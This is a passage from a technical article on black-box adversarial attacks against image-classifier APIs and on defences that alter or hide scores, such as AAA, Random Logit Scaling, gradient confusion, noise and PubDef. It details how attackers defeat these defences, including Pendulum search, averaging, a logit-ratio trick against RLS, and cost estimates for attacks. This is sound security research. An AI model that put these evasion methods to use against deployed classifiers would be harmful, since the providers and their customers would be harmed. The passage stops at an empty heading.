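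An attacker who only wants adversarial examples doesn't need a highly accurate copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues mention concurrent work by Papernot and colleagues in which copies that agreed with the target on only about 80 per cent of inputs still produced adversarial examples that transferred with high probability.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy and transfer separately on much larger networks. The smallest had 486,011 parameters, compared with 2,225 for the largest neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied. The targets classified handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The attacker knew the target's architecture, had 5 to 50 real pictures per class, and trained surrogates on either the labels or the full set of probabilities that the target returned for these pictures.

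Access to probabilities rather than labels alone raised the surrogate's agreement with the target by at most three percentage points, but it made adversarial examples transfer better. With 50 pictures per class and a perturbation budget of 64/255, untargeted attacks on the digit classifier succeeded 48 per cent of the time with labels and 65 per cent with probabilities. For targeted attacks, probabilities raised the success rate from 16 to 20 per cent on digits and from 25 to 35 per cent on traffic signs. Untargeted attacks on traffic signs succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time even with labels, so probabilities could add little.

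The two results are compatible. A surrogate can agree with the target on ordinary pictures just by putting them on the correct side of the boundary, and most of them lie well away from it. An adversarial example, however, depends on the direction in which the surrogate's loss rises, and probabilities contain information about slopes that labels omit.

Attackers can partly make up for missing scores with more queries. In another experiment, Juuti and colleagues started with ten real digits per class and used only labels. They repeatedly altered the pictures by following the surrogate's gradient towards other classes, used the target to label the results, and retrained the surrogate on the larger set. After 102,400 queries, untargeted attacks succeeded about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the surrogate trained on 500 pictures with probabilities. Some of the improvement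 may come from a different method of making the adversarial examples.

At RayS's rate of 328 queries per picture, an attacker could use 102,400 queries to attack about 312 pictures one by one. Building a surrogate therefore makes sense for an attacker who has many pictures to alter or cannot query the target during the attack.

These success rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. A budget of 64/255 is eight times the common 8/255 and allows easily visible changes. Knowing the architecture also helped the attacker. When Juuti and colleagues gave the surrogate a different number of layers from the target, untargeted transfer fell in 19 of 20 combinations, in one case by 85 per cent of its original level. A provider can keep its architecture private whether or not it returns scores.

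### Surrogates that need no answers

An attacker may not need to train a surrogate, because anyone can download an image classifier trained on public data. Withholding scores does nothing against a transfer attack that uses such a classifier, because the attacker makes the adversarial image before contacting the provider and succeeds if the API returns a wrong label.

Transfer attacks can work well against undefended classifiers. Zheng and colleagues tried 98 pairings of transfer methods for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The most successful pairing combined the outputs of several surrogates and computed gradients on many transformed versions of each picture. Its average success rate across the targets was 78.5 per cent. Training data shared between surrogates and targets probably raises that figure, as in other transfer tests. Adversarially trained targets, like the one Djilani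 and colleagues attacked, can be much harder to fool.

An attacker who sees only labels can also combine transfer and query attacks. If an image altered to fool a public model doesn't fool the API, the attacker can enlarge the change until the label flips, bisect back towards the original image, and start a label-only query attack from the resulting image.

Attacking a single picture costs little when the classifier is undefended. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the highest price Li and colleagues found in 2019, Square Attack's 73 queries cost about 11 cents and RayS's 328 cost about 49 cents. Withholding scores would therefore add roughly 38 cents to the cost of a query attack. A successful transfer from a public model takes one query and costs 0.15 cents, with or without the scores.

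## Is it better to return altered scores than to hide them?

Withholding scores makes an undefended classifier a little harder to attack, but honest customers lose the scores too. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 pictures to a classifier that labels 920 of them correctly. The customer accepts any label with a score of at least 0.90 and has staff check the other 150 pictures, which include 60 of the 80 errors. Without scores, the staff would have to check about 750 randomly chosen pictures to find as many errors.

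*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives two examples of systems that depend on scores. Medical systems need to act only on high-confidence outputs. Systems that detect pictures unlike the training data use the gap between the top two scores, which is usually smaller for such pictures.

These uses work best when the scores are calibrated, which means that the classifier is right on 80 per cent of the pictures it scores at 0.80, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a classifier falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

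ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total number of predictions. If a model gives 800 of 1,000 pictures a score of 0.95 and classifies 90 per cent of them correctly, its score is off by 0.05 for that group. If it gives the other 200 a score of 0.60 and classifies 60 per cent of them correctly, its score there is exact. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04.

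Modern networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on a separate set of images. This changes the scores but not their order, so the label stays the same. A provider can mislead attackers in the same way, by altering the scores after the classifier has computed them.

### Returning fewer scores or fewer digits

The simplest compromise is to return scores for only the top few classes. This does little against an untargeted attack. Until Square Attack succeeds, it compares only the two highest scores, so a list of two contains everything it uses. A short list is a bigger obstacle to a targeted attack. On a classifier with a thousand classes, an attacker who wants the label "truck" gets no score for "truck" until that class reaches the top few.

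A provider can also round the scores. In the earlier example, raising one red value by one step moved the cat score from 0.8700 to 0.8703. Rounded to two decimals, both scores are 0.87, and the attacker learns nothing. But the attacker can use a larger probe. If the slope stays the same, raising the value by 17 steps gives 0.8751, which rounds to 0.88, and lowering it by 17 steps gives 0.8649, which rounds to 0.86. The estimated slope is 0.02 divided by 34/255, or 0.15, which is about twice the true slope but has the right sign. The probe can exceed the perturbation budget of 8/255 because only the final picture has to stay within it.

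Random search already makes large changes. A seven-by-seven-pixel square contains 147 values. Suppose their slopes are a tenth as steep as that of the red value, and the attack moves each value across its full allowed range. The score changes by about 0.07 if all the changes push it the same way and by about 0.006 if they push it in random directions. Rounding to two decimals would hide some of these changes but not the larger ones, and would hide more later in the attack, when the squares are smaller.

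An attacker can also look for a picture whose score is almost exactly 0.875. The API then returns 0.87 or 0.88 depending on whether a tiny change to the picture lowers or raises the score, just as a tiny change at the decision boundary determines which label it returns. The attacker can therefore use the methods of a label-only attack without first finding the decision boundary.

Rounding gives the most protection on pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence. Scores of 0.9990 and 0.9985 both become 1.00, so the attacker has no guidance until the score falls below 0.995. Rounding changes each score by at most 0.005, so customers lose little precision. It is unclear how many more queries an attacker who adapts to rounding would need to complete an attack.

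### Making progress look like failure

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed altering the scores so that a step towards the decision boundary looks like a step away from it. Their method, AAA, works on the margin, which is the top logit minus the second-highest. The cat photograph has logits of 5 for cat and 3 for dog, so its margin is 2. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals six wide. Its linear version reflects each margin about the middle of its interval, c:

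reported margin = c − (true margin − c)

The middle of the interval from 0 to 6 is 3, so a true margin of 2 becomes a reported margin of 4. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 1, the reported margin rises to 5, so an attack that keeps only improvements discards the change.

For every answer, the service adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to bring the margin close to the false target and the top score close to its temperature-scaled value. The label almost never changes, because the target margin stays positive. Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment increased computing time from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds per picture.

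Square Attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per picture, reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.09 per cent. Under the same attack, the classifier had 80.59 per cent accuracy with linear AAA, and an adversarially trained classifier had 67.44 per cent. AAA also reduced the calibration error from 3.52 to 2.46 per cent, although a provider could probably get a similar improvement from temperature scaling alone.

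These results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic, because discovering the defence would take queries and effort. But reflecting a number twice returns the original, so an attacker who knows the interval width can turn a reported margin of 4 back into 2. The recovered margins would be approximate, because the adjusted logits only come close to their targets. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler countermeasure, searching in the direction that seems wrong, which reduced accuracy under linear AAA from 81 to 57 per cent after only 100 queries.

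They therefore also designed a version based on a sine curve. As the true margin falls from 4.5 to 1.5, the reported margin rises smoothly from 0.3 to 5.7. Below a true margin of 1.5, both fall. An attack that searched in the opposite direction still left 76 per cent accuracy after 100 queries, compared with 78 per cent under the ordinary attack.

Dashtbani and colleagues found a better countermeasure, called Pendulum. The attacker searches for a lower margin until several attempts in a row fail, then for a higher one until several fail again, and keeps alternating. This gets the attack past the false hills. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with sine AAA and a budget of 0.05, switching after ten failures raised Square Attack's success rate from 46 to 81 per cent. The average number of queries in successful attacks rose from 115 to 2,946, so AAA still made the attack require many more queries.

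### Scaling the logits at random

Random Logit Scaling, or RLS, is the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues themselves proposed. For each query, the service draws a new random number m from a fixed range, such as 0.5 to 10, and multiplies all the logits by it before computing the probabilities. If p and p′ are the original and altered probabilities, then for any two classes i and j

p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ

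A ratio above 1 stays above 1 for any positive m, so the classes keep their order and the label never changes. The cat photograph's true score of 0.81 becomes 0.46 if m is 0.5, 0.98 if m is 2, and practically 1 if m is 10.

This noise does lasting damage to random search. A small m can make a useless change look like a large improvement, so the attack keeps the change. The attack then compares later pictures with that falsely low score and rejects real improvements whose scores aren't lower still.

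Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier, with 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100 to 60 per cent with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 43 per cent with m between 0.5 and 1,000. On ImageNet, it fell from 100 per cent to 60 and 49 per cent for the same two ranges.

The wider range protects better because it leaves little information in the scores. With a typical m of several hundred, nearly every picture gets a top score of 1, so the customer gets little more than a label. The ResNet-18 is wrong on 4.47 per cent of the test pictures, so a service that always reported complete confidence would have a calibration error of 0.0447. RLS with the wider range has an error of 0.0448, compared with 0.0268 for the undefended classifier. The narrower range is not much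 better, at 0.0401. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that RLS suits applications that need the top label more than accurate confidence.

An attacker who knows about RLS can send the same picture several times and average the scores. With the narrower range, averaging raised Square Attack's success rate from 40 per cent of pictures with one answer per step to 55 per cent with ten and 74 per cent with a hundred.

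Averaging may not even be necessary, because m cancels out if the attacker divides one logarithm by another:

ln(p′_cat/p′_dog) / ln(p′_cat/p′_frog) = m(5 − 3) / m(5 − 2) = 2/3

This ratio is the same for every m, and it reaches zero exactly when the dog and cat scores are equal. An attacker could therefore try to lower it using one query per step. The attack needs scores for three classes with many digits, so it would fail if the scores were rounded or if m were so large that the smaller probabilities vanished. Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except m, but their adaptive tests use only averaging. The narrower range may therefore protect less well than they report.

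### Pointing the gradient the wrong way

Javeri and colleagues later proposed gradient confusion, which uses the classifier's weights to decide how to alter the scores. Let f be the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. The service looks for altered probabilities ỹ, close to the true probabilities y, that

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The limit ξ, set at 0.5 in the tests, applies to the sum of the changes in all the probabilities. The calculation has four steps:

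1. Compute how every logit changes with every value in the picture.
2. Use this to work out which gradient the altered scores should suggest to the attacker.
3. Search for probabilities within the limit that come close to suggesting it, and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. If a different class has come out on top, swap its probability with that of the original top class.

The last step guarantees that the label stays the same. The whole calculation makes classifying a picture take about 15 per cent longer.

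Javeri and colleagues compared their method with the others on 1,000 pictures, with up to 1,000 queries for each and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The first three columns of figures are for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The last column gives the average sum of absolute changes in the probabilities on ImageNet, which can be at most 2. Input noise, a different kind of defence, adds random noise to the picture before classifying it.

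| Defence | Square Attack success | SignHunter success | Accuracy lost on clean pictures | Average change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | – | – |
| Input noise | 80.5% | 66.5% | 1% | 0.11 |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 21.1% | 0% | 0.33 |
| AAA, sine version | 43.4% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0% | 0.58 |

Gradient confusion gave the best protection here, but it also changed the scores most. Its average change of 0.58 means that 0.29 of the total probability moved from some classes to others, enough to turn a score of 0.90 into 0.61. Javeri and colleagues do not report gradient confusion's calibration error. AAA gave better protection on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier with a different architecture, where Square Attack succeeded 27 per cent of the time against AAA and 34 per cent against gradient confusion.

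It is also unclear why the method works so well. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores on ten CIFAR-10 pictures over 100 steps of Square Attack. The average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees. If the slopes stay constant, an attacker who follows a gradient 27 degrees off still makes 89 per cent as much progress per step as one who follows the true gradient. A very small random probe would move the score the wrong way 15 per cent of the time (27 degrees divided by 180). These errors seem too small to explain the fall in Square Attack's success from 99 to 31 per cent. Square Attack makes large changes, so sudden jumps in the altered scores may matter more than the angle.

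The tests against informed attackers are weak. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging, which was designed to beat random defences, and Pendulum, which was designed to beat AAA. On ViT-B/16 these succeeded 24 and 30 per cent of the time respectively, less often than the ordinary Square Attack. Gradient confusion always returns the same scores for the same picture, so averaging ten answers wastes nine queries. An attack designed to beat gradient confusion might do much better. Tests from another group would also help, since this paper and the one on RLS come from the same university department and share an author.

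### An attacker who ignores the scores

RLS and gradient confusion preserve every label, and AAA preserves nearly all of them. A label-only attack works exactly as well against a defence that preserves every label as it does against no defence. The attack chooses each query using only the labels it has already received, so it sends the same queries and receives the same labels with or without the defence. If the attack makes random choices, this holds for each sequence of choices.

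Altering scores without changing labels can't protect a classifier better than hiding the scores, because an attacker can always discard the altered scores and run an attack that needs only labels. Altering scores protects equally well only if the attacker can do no better than discard them.

The 80.59 per cent accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack therefore may not hold against other attacks that use the same number of queries. Against AAA, an attacker would probably do better with the label-only attack RayS, which needed a median of 328 queries at 8/255, than with Pendulum, which needed an average of 2,946, although the two figures come from different classifiers.

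Chen et al. and Dashtbani et al. acknowledge that their defences don't stop label-only attacks, but they consider this a minor weakness because such attacks need thousands of queries instead of dozens. HopSkipJump does need thousands, but RayS doesn't in the untargeted ℓ∞ case. If label-only attacks need about five times as many queries as score-based ones, then altering the scores can increase the number of queries needed for this kind of attack by a factor of at most about five.

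Altered scores are therefore better than hidden ones only if customers can still use them. AAA has the strongest case because its scores were better calibrated than the originals, but it also has the clearest weakness against informed attackers. RLS with a wide range comes close to hiding the scores, and unlike a label-only interface, it misleads customers by telling them that the classifier is certain. A provider whose customers don't use scores has no reason to choose any of the three.

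### Adding noise to the picture

A defence has to change some labels to slow down a label-only attack. Qin and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in 2021. Before classifying each picture, the service adds random noise to every value:

answer = f(x + νr)

Here r is a fresh list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and ν sets the size of the noise. With ν = 0.02, a typical value moves by about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

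The noise changes the scores slightly on each query, which hides the effect of small probes. Near the decision boundary it can also change the label. This disrupts bisection, because one wrong label makes the attacker keep the wrong half of the line. If each of the last four queries has a 30 per cent chance of returning the wrong label, the chance of getting all four right is 24 per cent. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this takes more queries. PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump, is designed to handle this randomness.

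The noise also lowers accuracy for honest customers, because it changes the labels the model gives to some ordinary pictures. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, input noise raised accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack from 0.09 to 49.15 per cent, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.78 to 91.05 per cent. Zimmer and colleagues measured a much larger loss of clean accuracy when they used noise against label-only attacks. With ν = 0.07, noise raised robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by almost 13 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by almost 30.

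### Adding noise only to doubtful pictures

Zimmer and colleagues reduce this drawback by applying the noise only when the classifier's top score is below a threshold τ. Most ordinary pictures score above τ, so they get their usual answer. A label-only attack has to query low-scoring pictures because it searches for the decision boundary, where the top two scores are equal and so can't be above 0.5.

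They tested this on CIFAR-10 against PopSkipJump, with 20,000 queries per picture and an ℓ₂ budget of 3. These are the results for ν = 0.05:

| Apply noise when the top score is below | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 (always) | 82% | 71% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.8 recovers 12 points of clean accuracy but loses 12 points of robust accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the provider's queries come from attackers. Some other settings improve one kind of accuracy without reducing the other. With ν = 0.02, robust accuracy was 62 per cent at a threshold of 0.97, compared with 53 per cent when the noise was always on, and clean accuracy was 94 per cent in both cases.

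That nine-point gain is uncertain because Zimmer and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 100 pictures. With that sample size, a figure near 50 per cent has a standard error of about five points.

They also combined the threshold with JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the picture without randomness, and tested it against SurFree, a label-only attack that uses the shape of the boundary. They report that this raised robust accuracy by up to 34 points on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the results are erratic. At one compression setting on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, robust accuracy was 79, 47, 90, 51 and 94 per cent as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Swings this large are hard to attribute to the choice of pictures, so SurFree's success may depend heavily on small details of the defence.

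Adversarial training did better against PopSkipJump, the stronger attack. At a clean accuracy of about 91 per cent on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 83 per cent against this attack, while the best threshold defence had 43 per cent. Against SurFree, the threshold defence did better, with 84 per cent compared with 76 per cent for adversarial training. The threshold defence needs no training, so a provider can add it to an existing classifier.

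Zimmer and colleagues tested their defence only against label-only attacks, and returning scores would probably weaken it. If the cat photograph has a score of 0.87 and the threshold is 0.8, a score-based attacker gets exact scores until the cat score falls below 0.8. The noise starts below 0.8, where honest customers most need reliable scores because they would send those pictures to a person for checking.

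## Why can a classifier resist transferred examples and still fall to queries?

Hiding or altering scores does not stop adversarial images prepared on a surrogate model, so a provider worried about transfer attacks has to change the classifier itself. Several training methods make most transferred examples fail, but some of the resulting classifiers can still be fooled within a thousand queries. A transferred example has to cross the classifier's decision boundary in a direction chosen on another model, while an attacker who can query the classifier can search for the shortest way across.

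### Distance and direction

Suppose the boundary near the cat photograph is flat, and let r be the ℓ₂ distance from the photograph to its nearest point. An attacker moves the photograph a distance ε in the direction given by a surrogate's gradient. Let s be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the target's own gradient, which points straight at the boundary. The step brings the picture closer to the boundary by sε, so the label changes when

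sε ≥ r.

Suppose the boundary is at distance r = 1 and the transferred step has length ε = 3. If s = 0.5, the step moves the input 1.5 toward the boundary and crosses it. If s = 0.25, it moves the input only 0.75 and falls short. In both cases, a query attacker who finds the right direction needs a step of only 1.

Now suppose the provider retrains the classifier, which cuts s to 0.1 but also cuts r to 0.5. The distance to the boundary along the surrogate's direction is r/s, which is now 5. The transferred step covers only 0.3 of the 0.5 needed to reach the boundary, so it still fails, but the query attacker now needs a step of only 0.5.

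| Case | r | s | Distance along the surrogate's direction (r/s) | Transfer with ε = 3 | Shortest step that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | succeeds | 1 |
| Poor surrogate | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | fails | 1 |
| After retraining | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | fails | 0.5 |

A transfer test measures the ratio r/s, so on its own it can't show whether a defence moved the boundary farther away or only made the surrogate's direction less useful.

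The same condition follows from the loss. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the loss as a straight slope near the picture and find that a transferred ℓ₂ step raises the target's loss by

Δℓ = ε · s · ‖∇ℓ‖₂,

where ‖∇ℓ‖₂ is the length of the target's gradient. With full access to the weights s is 1, so s is the fraction of the full-access increase that survives the transfer. In the running example the cat logit is 5 and the dog logit is 3. Let the loss be the dog logit minus the cat logit, so that it has to rise by 2 before the label changes. If the gradient has length 2, then r is 2/2 = 1. A gradient of length 4 would halve r to 0.5. The steeper slope helps every attacker, but a surrogate with s = 0.1 would still raise the loss by only 1.2.

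*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had already used the cosine to measure how alike two models are. Demontis and colleagues give a reason why it should predict transfer. They also tested the effect of gradient length, using classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. For each type of classifier, they compared a simpler version with a more complex one. The simpler version had smaller gradients and withstood full-access attacks better.

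Real boundaries curve, so r/s is only a guide. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) shows that an example transfers if and only if the original and altered pictures lie on opposite sides of one of the target's own boundaries. The two models don't have to be alike anywhere else, though in practice they often are. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the gap between two models' boundaries is smaller than the distance from the picture to either boundary, so a step that crosses one often crosses both. Going well past the surrogate's boundary also helps, and Demontis and colleagues recommend using the whole budget to do so rather than stopping when the label first changes.

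A query attacker's estimate of the direction can be as poor as a surrogate's. In the earlier example, the estimate from 50 random probes had a cosine of about 0.13. But the errors in this estimate are random, so sending more probes reduces them, whereas consulting a surrogate again repeats the same error. The query attacker also uses new responses from the classifier at each step.

### When the classifier's own gradient misleads

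When the boundary is flat, the target's gradient points directly towards the nearest adversarial example. Gradient masking can leave r unchanged but make the loss bend so sharply near the photograph that the gradient there no longer points towards that example.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed how training can cause this. At the time, developers using adversarial training on ImageNet made each adversarial example with a single gradient step, because repeated steps required too much computation. A model can lower its loss on such examples equally well by moving its decision boundary away from the pictures or by curving its loss surface near them so that the single step produces a weak example.

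The comparison uses two copies of Inception-v3, one trained normally and one trained with single-step adversarial training. The figures are error rates for perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step along the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps along its own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
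| Random step using half the budget, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One step along the gradient of another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adversarial training did not come as close to solving the problem as the second row suggests. The hardened network made more errors on examples from Inception v4 than on examples from its own gradient. Ordinary training gives the opposite result, and this reversal is a telltale sign of gradient masking. A random step also did more damage than a first step along the gradient, and the cosine between the one-step perturbation and one from a multi-step attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A flatter loss surface doesn't explain this, because the average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17.

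Masking of this kind gives little protection against transfer or query attacks. A transfer attacker never uses the target's gradient. A score-based attacker who sends tiny probes around the original picture would recover the same misleading gradient, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacker could take the random step first and estimate the gradient there. Square Attack also works despite masking, as the earlier test on a digit classifier showed. A label-only attack probes at the boundary, so distortions close to the original picture probably affect it even less.

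### Training on other models' examples

Tramèr and colleagues closed off the shortcut with Ensemble Adversarial Training, in which the developer makes some of the adversarial training examples on the current model and the rest on other models whose weights stay fixed. The model in training can't weaken the examples made on other models, so it has to learn to classify them correctly.

The method worked well against transferred examples. The researchers attacked an Inception ResNet v2 network with 20 attacks built on models that they had kept out of its training. The highest error rate from any attack was 44.4 per cent with ordinary training, 34.5 per cent with single-step adversarial training and 27.0 per cent with the new method. On unaltered pictures, the error rate was 19.6 per cent with ordinary training and 20.2 per cent with the new method. The network came first of 70 entries in the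 opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not query the defences.

However, the networks did about as badly as those with single-step adversarial training against an attacker who had their weights. Many images still had adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size, but transferred perturbations no longer produced them. Tramèr and colleagues said they had not tested query attacks.

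Resistance to transfer can also weaken as attackers improve. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended models rely on different regions of a picture than ordinary models do, so a perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate's regions fails to transfer. They looked for a single perturbation that works on many copies of the picture, each shifted by up to ten pixels, which they did in practice by blurring the surrogate's gradient. Their best attack fooled eight defences 82 per cent of the time on average, and three of the eight were ensemble-trained networks. The defended classifiers had not changed, so r was the same. The attackers had presumably found directions with a higher s, although the gain could also come from the way real boundaries curve.

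### A decoy in front of the classifier

*Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2020) describes a defence that changes only the direction. The provider keeps the real classifier M hidden, for example inside a critical system, and gives the public a decoy. The decoy is M with a small extra network P in front, which alters each picture before it reaches M. An attacker can query the decoy without limit and then try the resulting examples on M.

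The provider keeps M's weights fixed and trains P to preserve M's top class while lowering the score of the class M ranks second. In the running example, M ranks dog just below cat, so the decoy learns to score cat far above dog. An attacker looking for the smallest change that moves an input out of "cat" may then push it toward "frog", which requires a larger change on M.

The defence worked best on SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, M labelled 81 per cent of the pictures correctly under the strongest transfer attacks, compared with 41 per cent when the decoy was trained only to imitate M. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget, the figures were 30 and 15 per cent respectively.

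M never changes, so its r doesn't either, and the whole gain comes from sending the attacker in a worse direction. Bernhard and colleagues accept that M must therefore be inaccessible to attackers, who could otherwise defeat the defence by running a label-only attack on M. A provider whose only product is an open API has no hidden M to protect in this way.

### PubDef and its attacker

The clearest evidence for the gap between robustness to transfer attacks and robustness to query attacks comes from PubDef, a defence that Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues built against one particular attacker (*PUBDEF*, 2023). This attacker can download every public model for the task, with full access to their weights, but cannot train or fine-tune a model. They can submit a few altered pictures to the target but cannot run a query attack.

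Sitawarin and colleagues deliberately limit their defense to transfer attacks from public models. They argue that a provider can hold off other attackers by keeping the weights secret, returning only labels, limiting the rate of queries and watching for suspicious traffic. None of these measures stops a transfer attack from a public model, so the researchers train the classifier to resist it.

An attack in this setting is a pairing of a public model with a method for making adversarial examples on it. The training minimises

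L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(x′ᵢ), y),

where L is the loss, f is the classifier in training, x′ᵢ is the example from the i-th pairing and πᵢ is its weight. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the examples don't depend on f, so the developer can make them all in advance. By the researchers' estimate, 50 passes through the training data cost as much as 26 passes of ordinary adversarial training. Drawing one pairing at random at each step generally worked about as well as using all of them.

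Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so the researchers sorted the models into four groups by how they had been trained: ordinarily, against ℓ∞ changes, against ℓ₂ changes, or against natural corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-10 they took one model from each group and made the adversarial examples with projected gradient descent alone. Leaving out the ℓ₂ model lowered the worst-case transfer accuracy from 88.6 to 60.1 per cent, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it to 56.9 per cent. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised transfer accuracy by about one point but lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

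The researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, including the shifted-copies method of Dong and colleagues, to get 264 transfer attacks. They assumed the attacker would pick the most successful one. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy under attack was 88.6 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the best published adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture. On unaltered images, PubDef's accuracy was 96.1 per cent, almost the same as with no defence, while the adversarially trained classifier's was 85.3 per cent.

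PubDef was trained against only four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 90.3 per cent against those four, and the unfamiliar attacks lowered it by only 1.7 points. Attacks built on several public models did no better than the best attack built on a single model.

### PubDef against everyone else

Projected gradient descent reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0 per cent when the attacker has its weights. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran two kinds of query attack, without any of the protective measures they recommend. The table shows these results alongside the transfer results. The last column gives the average ℓ∞ change that the label-only attack HopSkipJump still needed after 1,000 queries, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

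| Classifier | No attack | Worst transfer attack | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 81.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 0.021 |
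| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% | 55.9% | 41.0% | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-100, PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.040 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 80.4% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 17.9% | 0.200 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 0.197 |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 0.181 |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy falls from 88.6 per cent against the worst transfer attack to 8.8 per cent against an attack using 1,000 queries. The adversarially trained classifier is about equally accurate against both.

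The HopSkipJump column gives the closest estimate of r here, though it uses a different distance measure. Each figure is an upper estimate because the attack may not have found the closest point. PubDef's boundary appears to be about 1.7 times as far away as the undefended classifier's and less than a third as far as the adversarially trained one's. PubDef still resists transfer best of the three, so its advantage over adversarial training must come mainly from direction.

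The 264 perturbations of a single CIFAR-10 picture can span at most 264 of its 3,072 dimensions. Training can push the decision boundary back in those directions but leave it close in others, which a query attacker can search. Sitawarin and colleagues found some evidence that the perturbations are concentrated in even fewer directions. Perturbations made on models trained against ℓ₂ changes had an average pairwise cosine of 0.24, whereas the cosine between random directions in 3,072 dimensions is typically only about 0.02 in size. For three pictures they examined closely, about 15 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among perturbations from each group of adversarially trained models. Perturbations from ordinarily trained models had an average cosine of only 0.04, so concentration alone may not explain why PubDef resists them too.

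The ImageNet figures for HopSkipJump are weak evidence about any of the classifiers, because the attack was probably still far from the nearest boundary after 1,000 queries. In the earlier comparison, it needed a median of 3,591 queries to reach 8/255 on an undefended ResNet-50. GeoDA, another label-only attack, showed clearer differences between the classifiers with the same number of queries. It needed an average change of 0.119 with no defence, 0.160 with PubDef and 0.166 with adversarial training.

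Hiding scores may be less useful on CIFAR-10 than the label-only results suggest. The average change of 0.047 is above the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, so 1,000 queries of HopSkipJump would often not be enough at that budget. But the researchers did not try RayS, which was much faster than HopSkipJump in the earlier comparison. If the earlier rough factor of five also holds for PubDef, a label-only attacker could match 1,000 queries of Square Attack with about 5,000, which would cost $7.50 per picture at the highest price from 2019. The defense would then depend mostly on rate limits and monitoring.

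A patient attacker could also train a private surrogate on pictures that the target has labelled, which falls outside PubDef's assumptions. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that this might get past the defence. The surrogate would be a copy of the target, so its gradient would probably align with the target's better than any public model's does.

### Adding noise to PubDef

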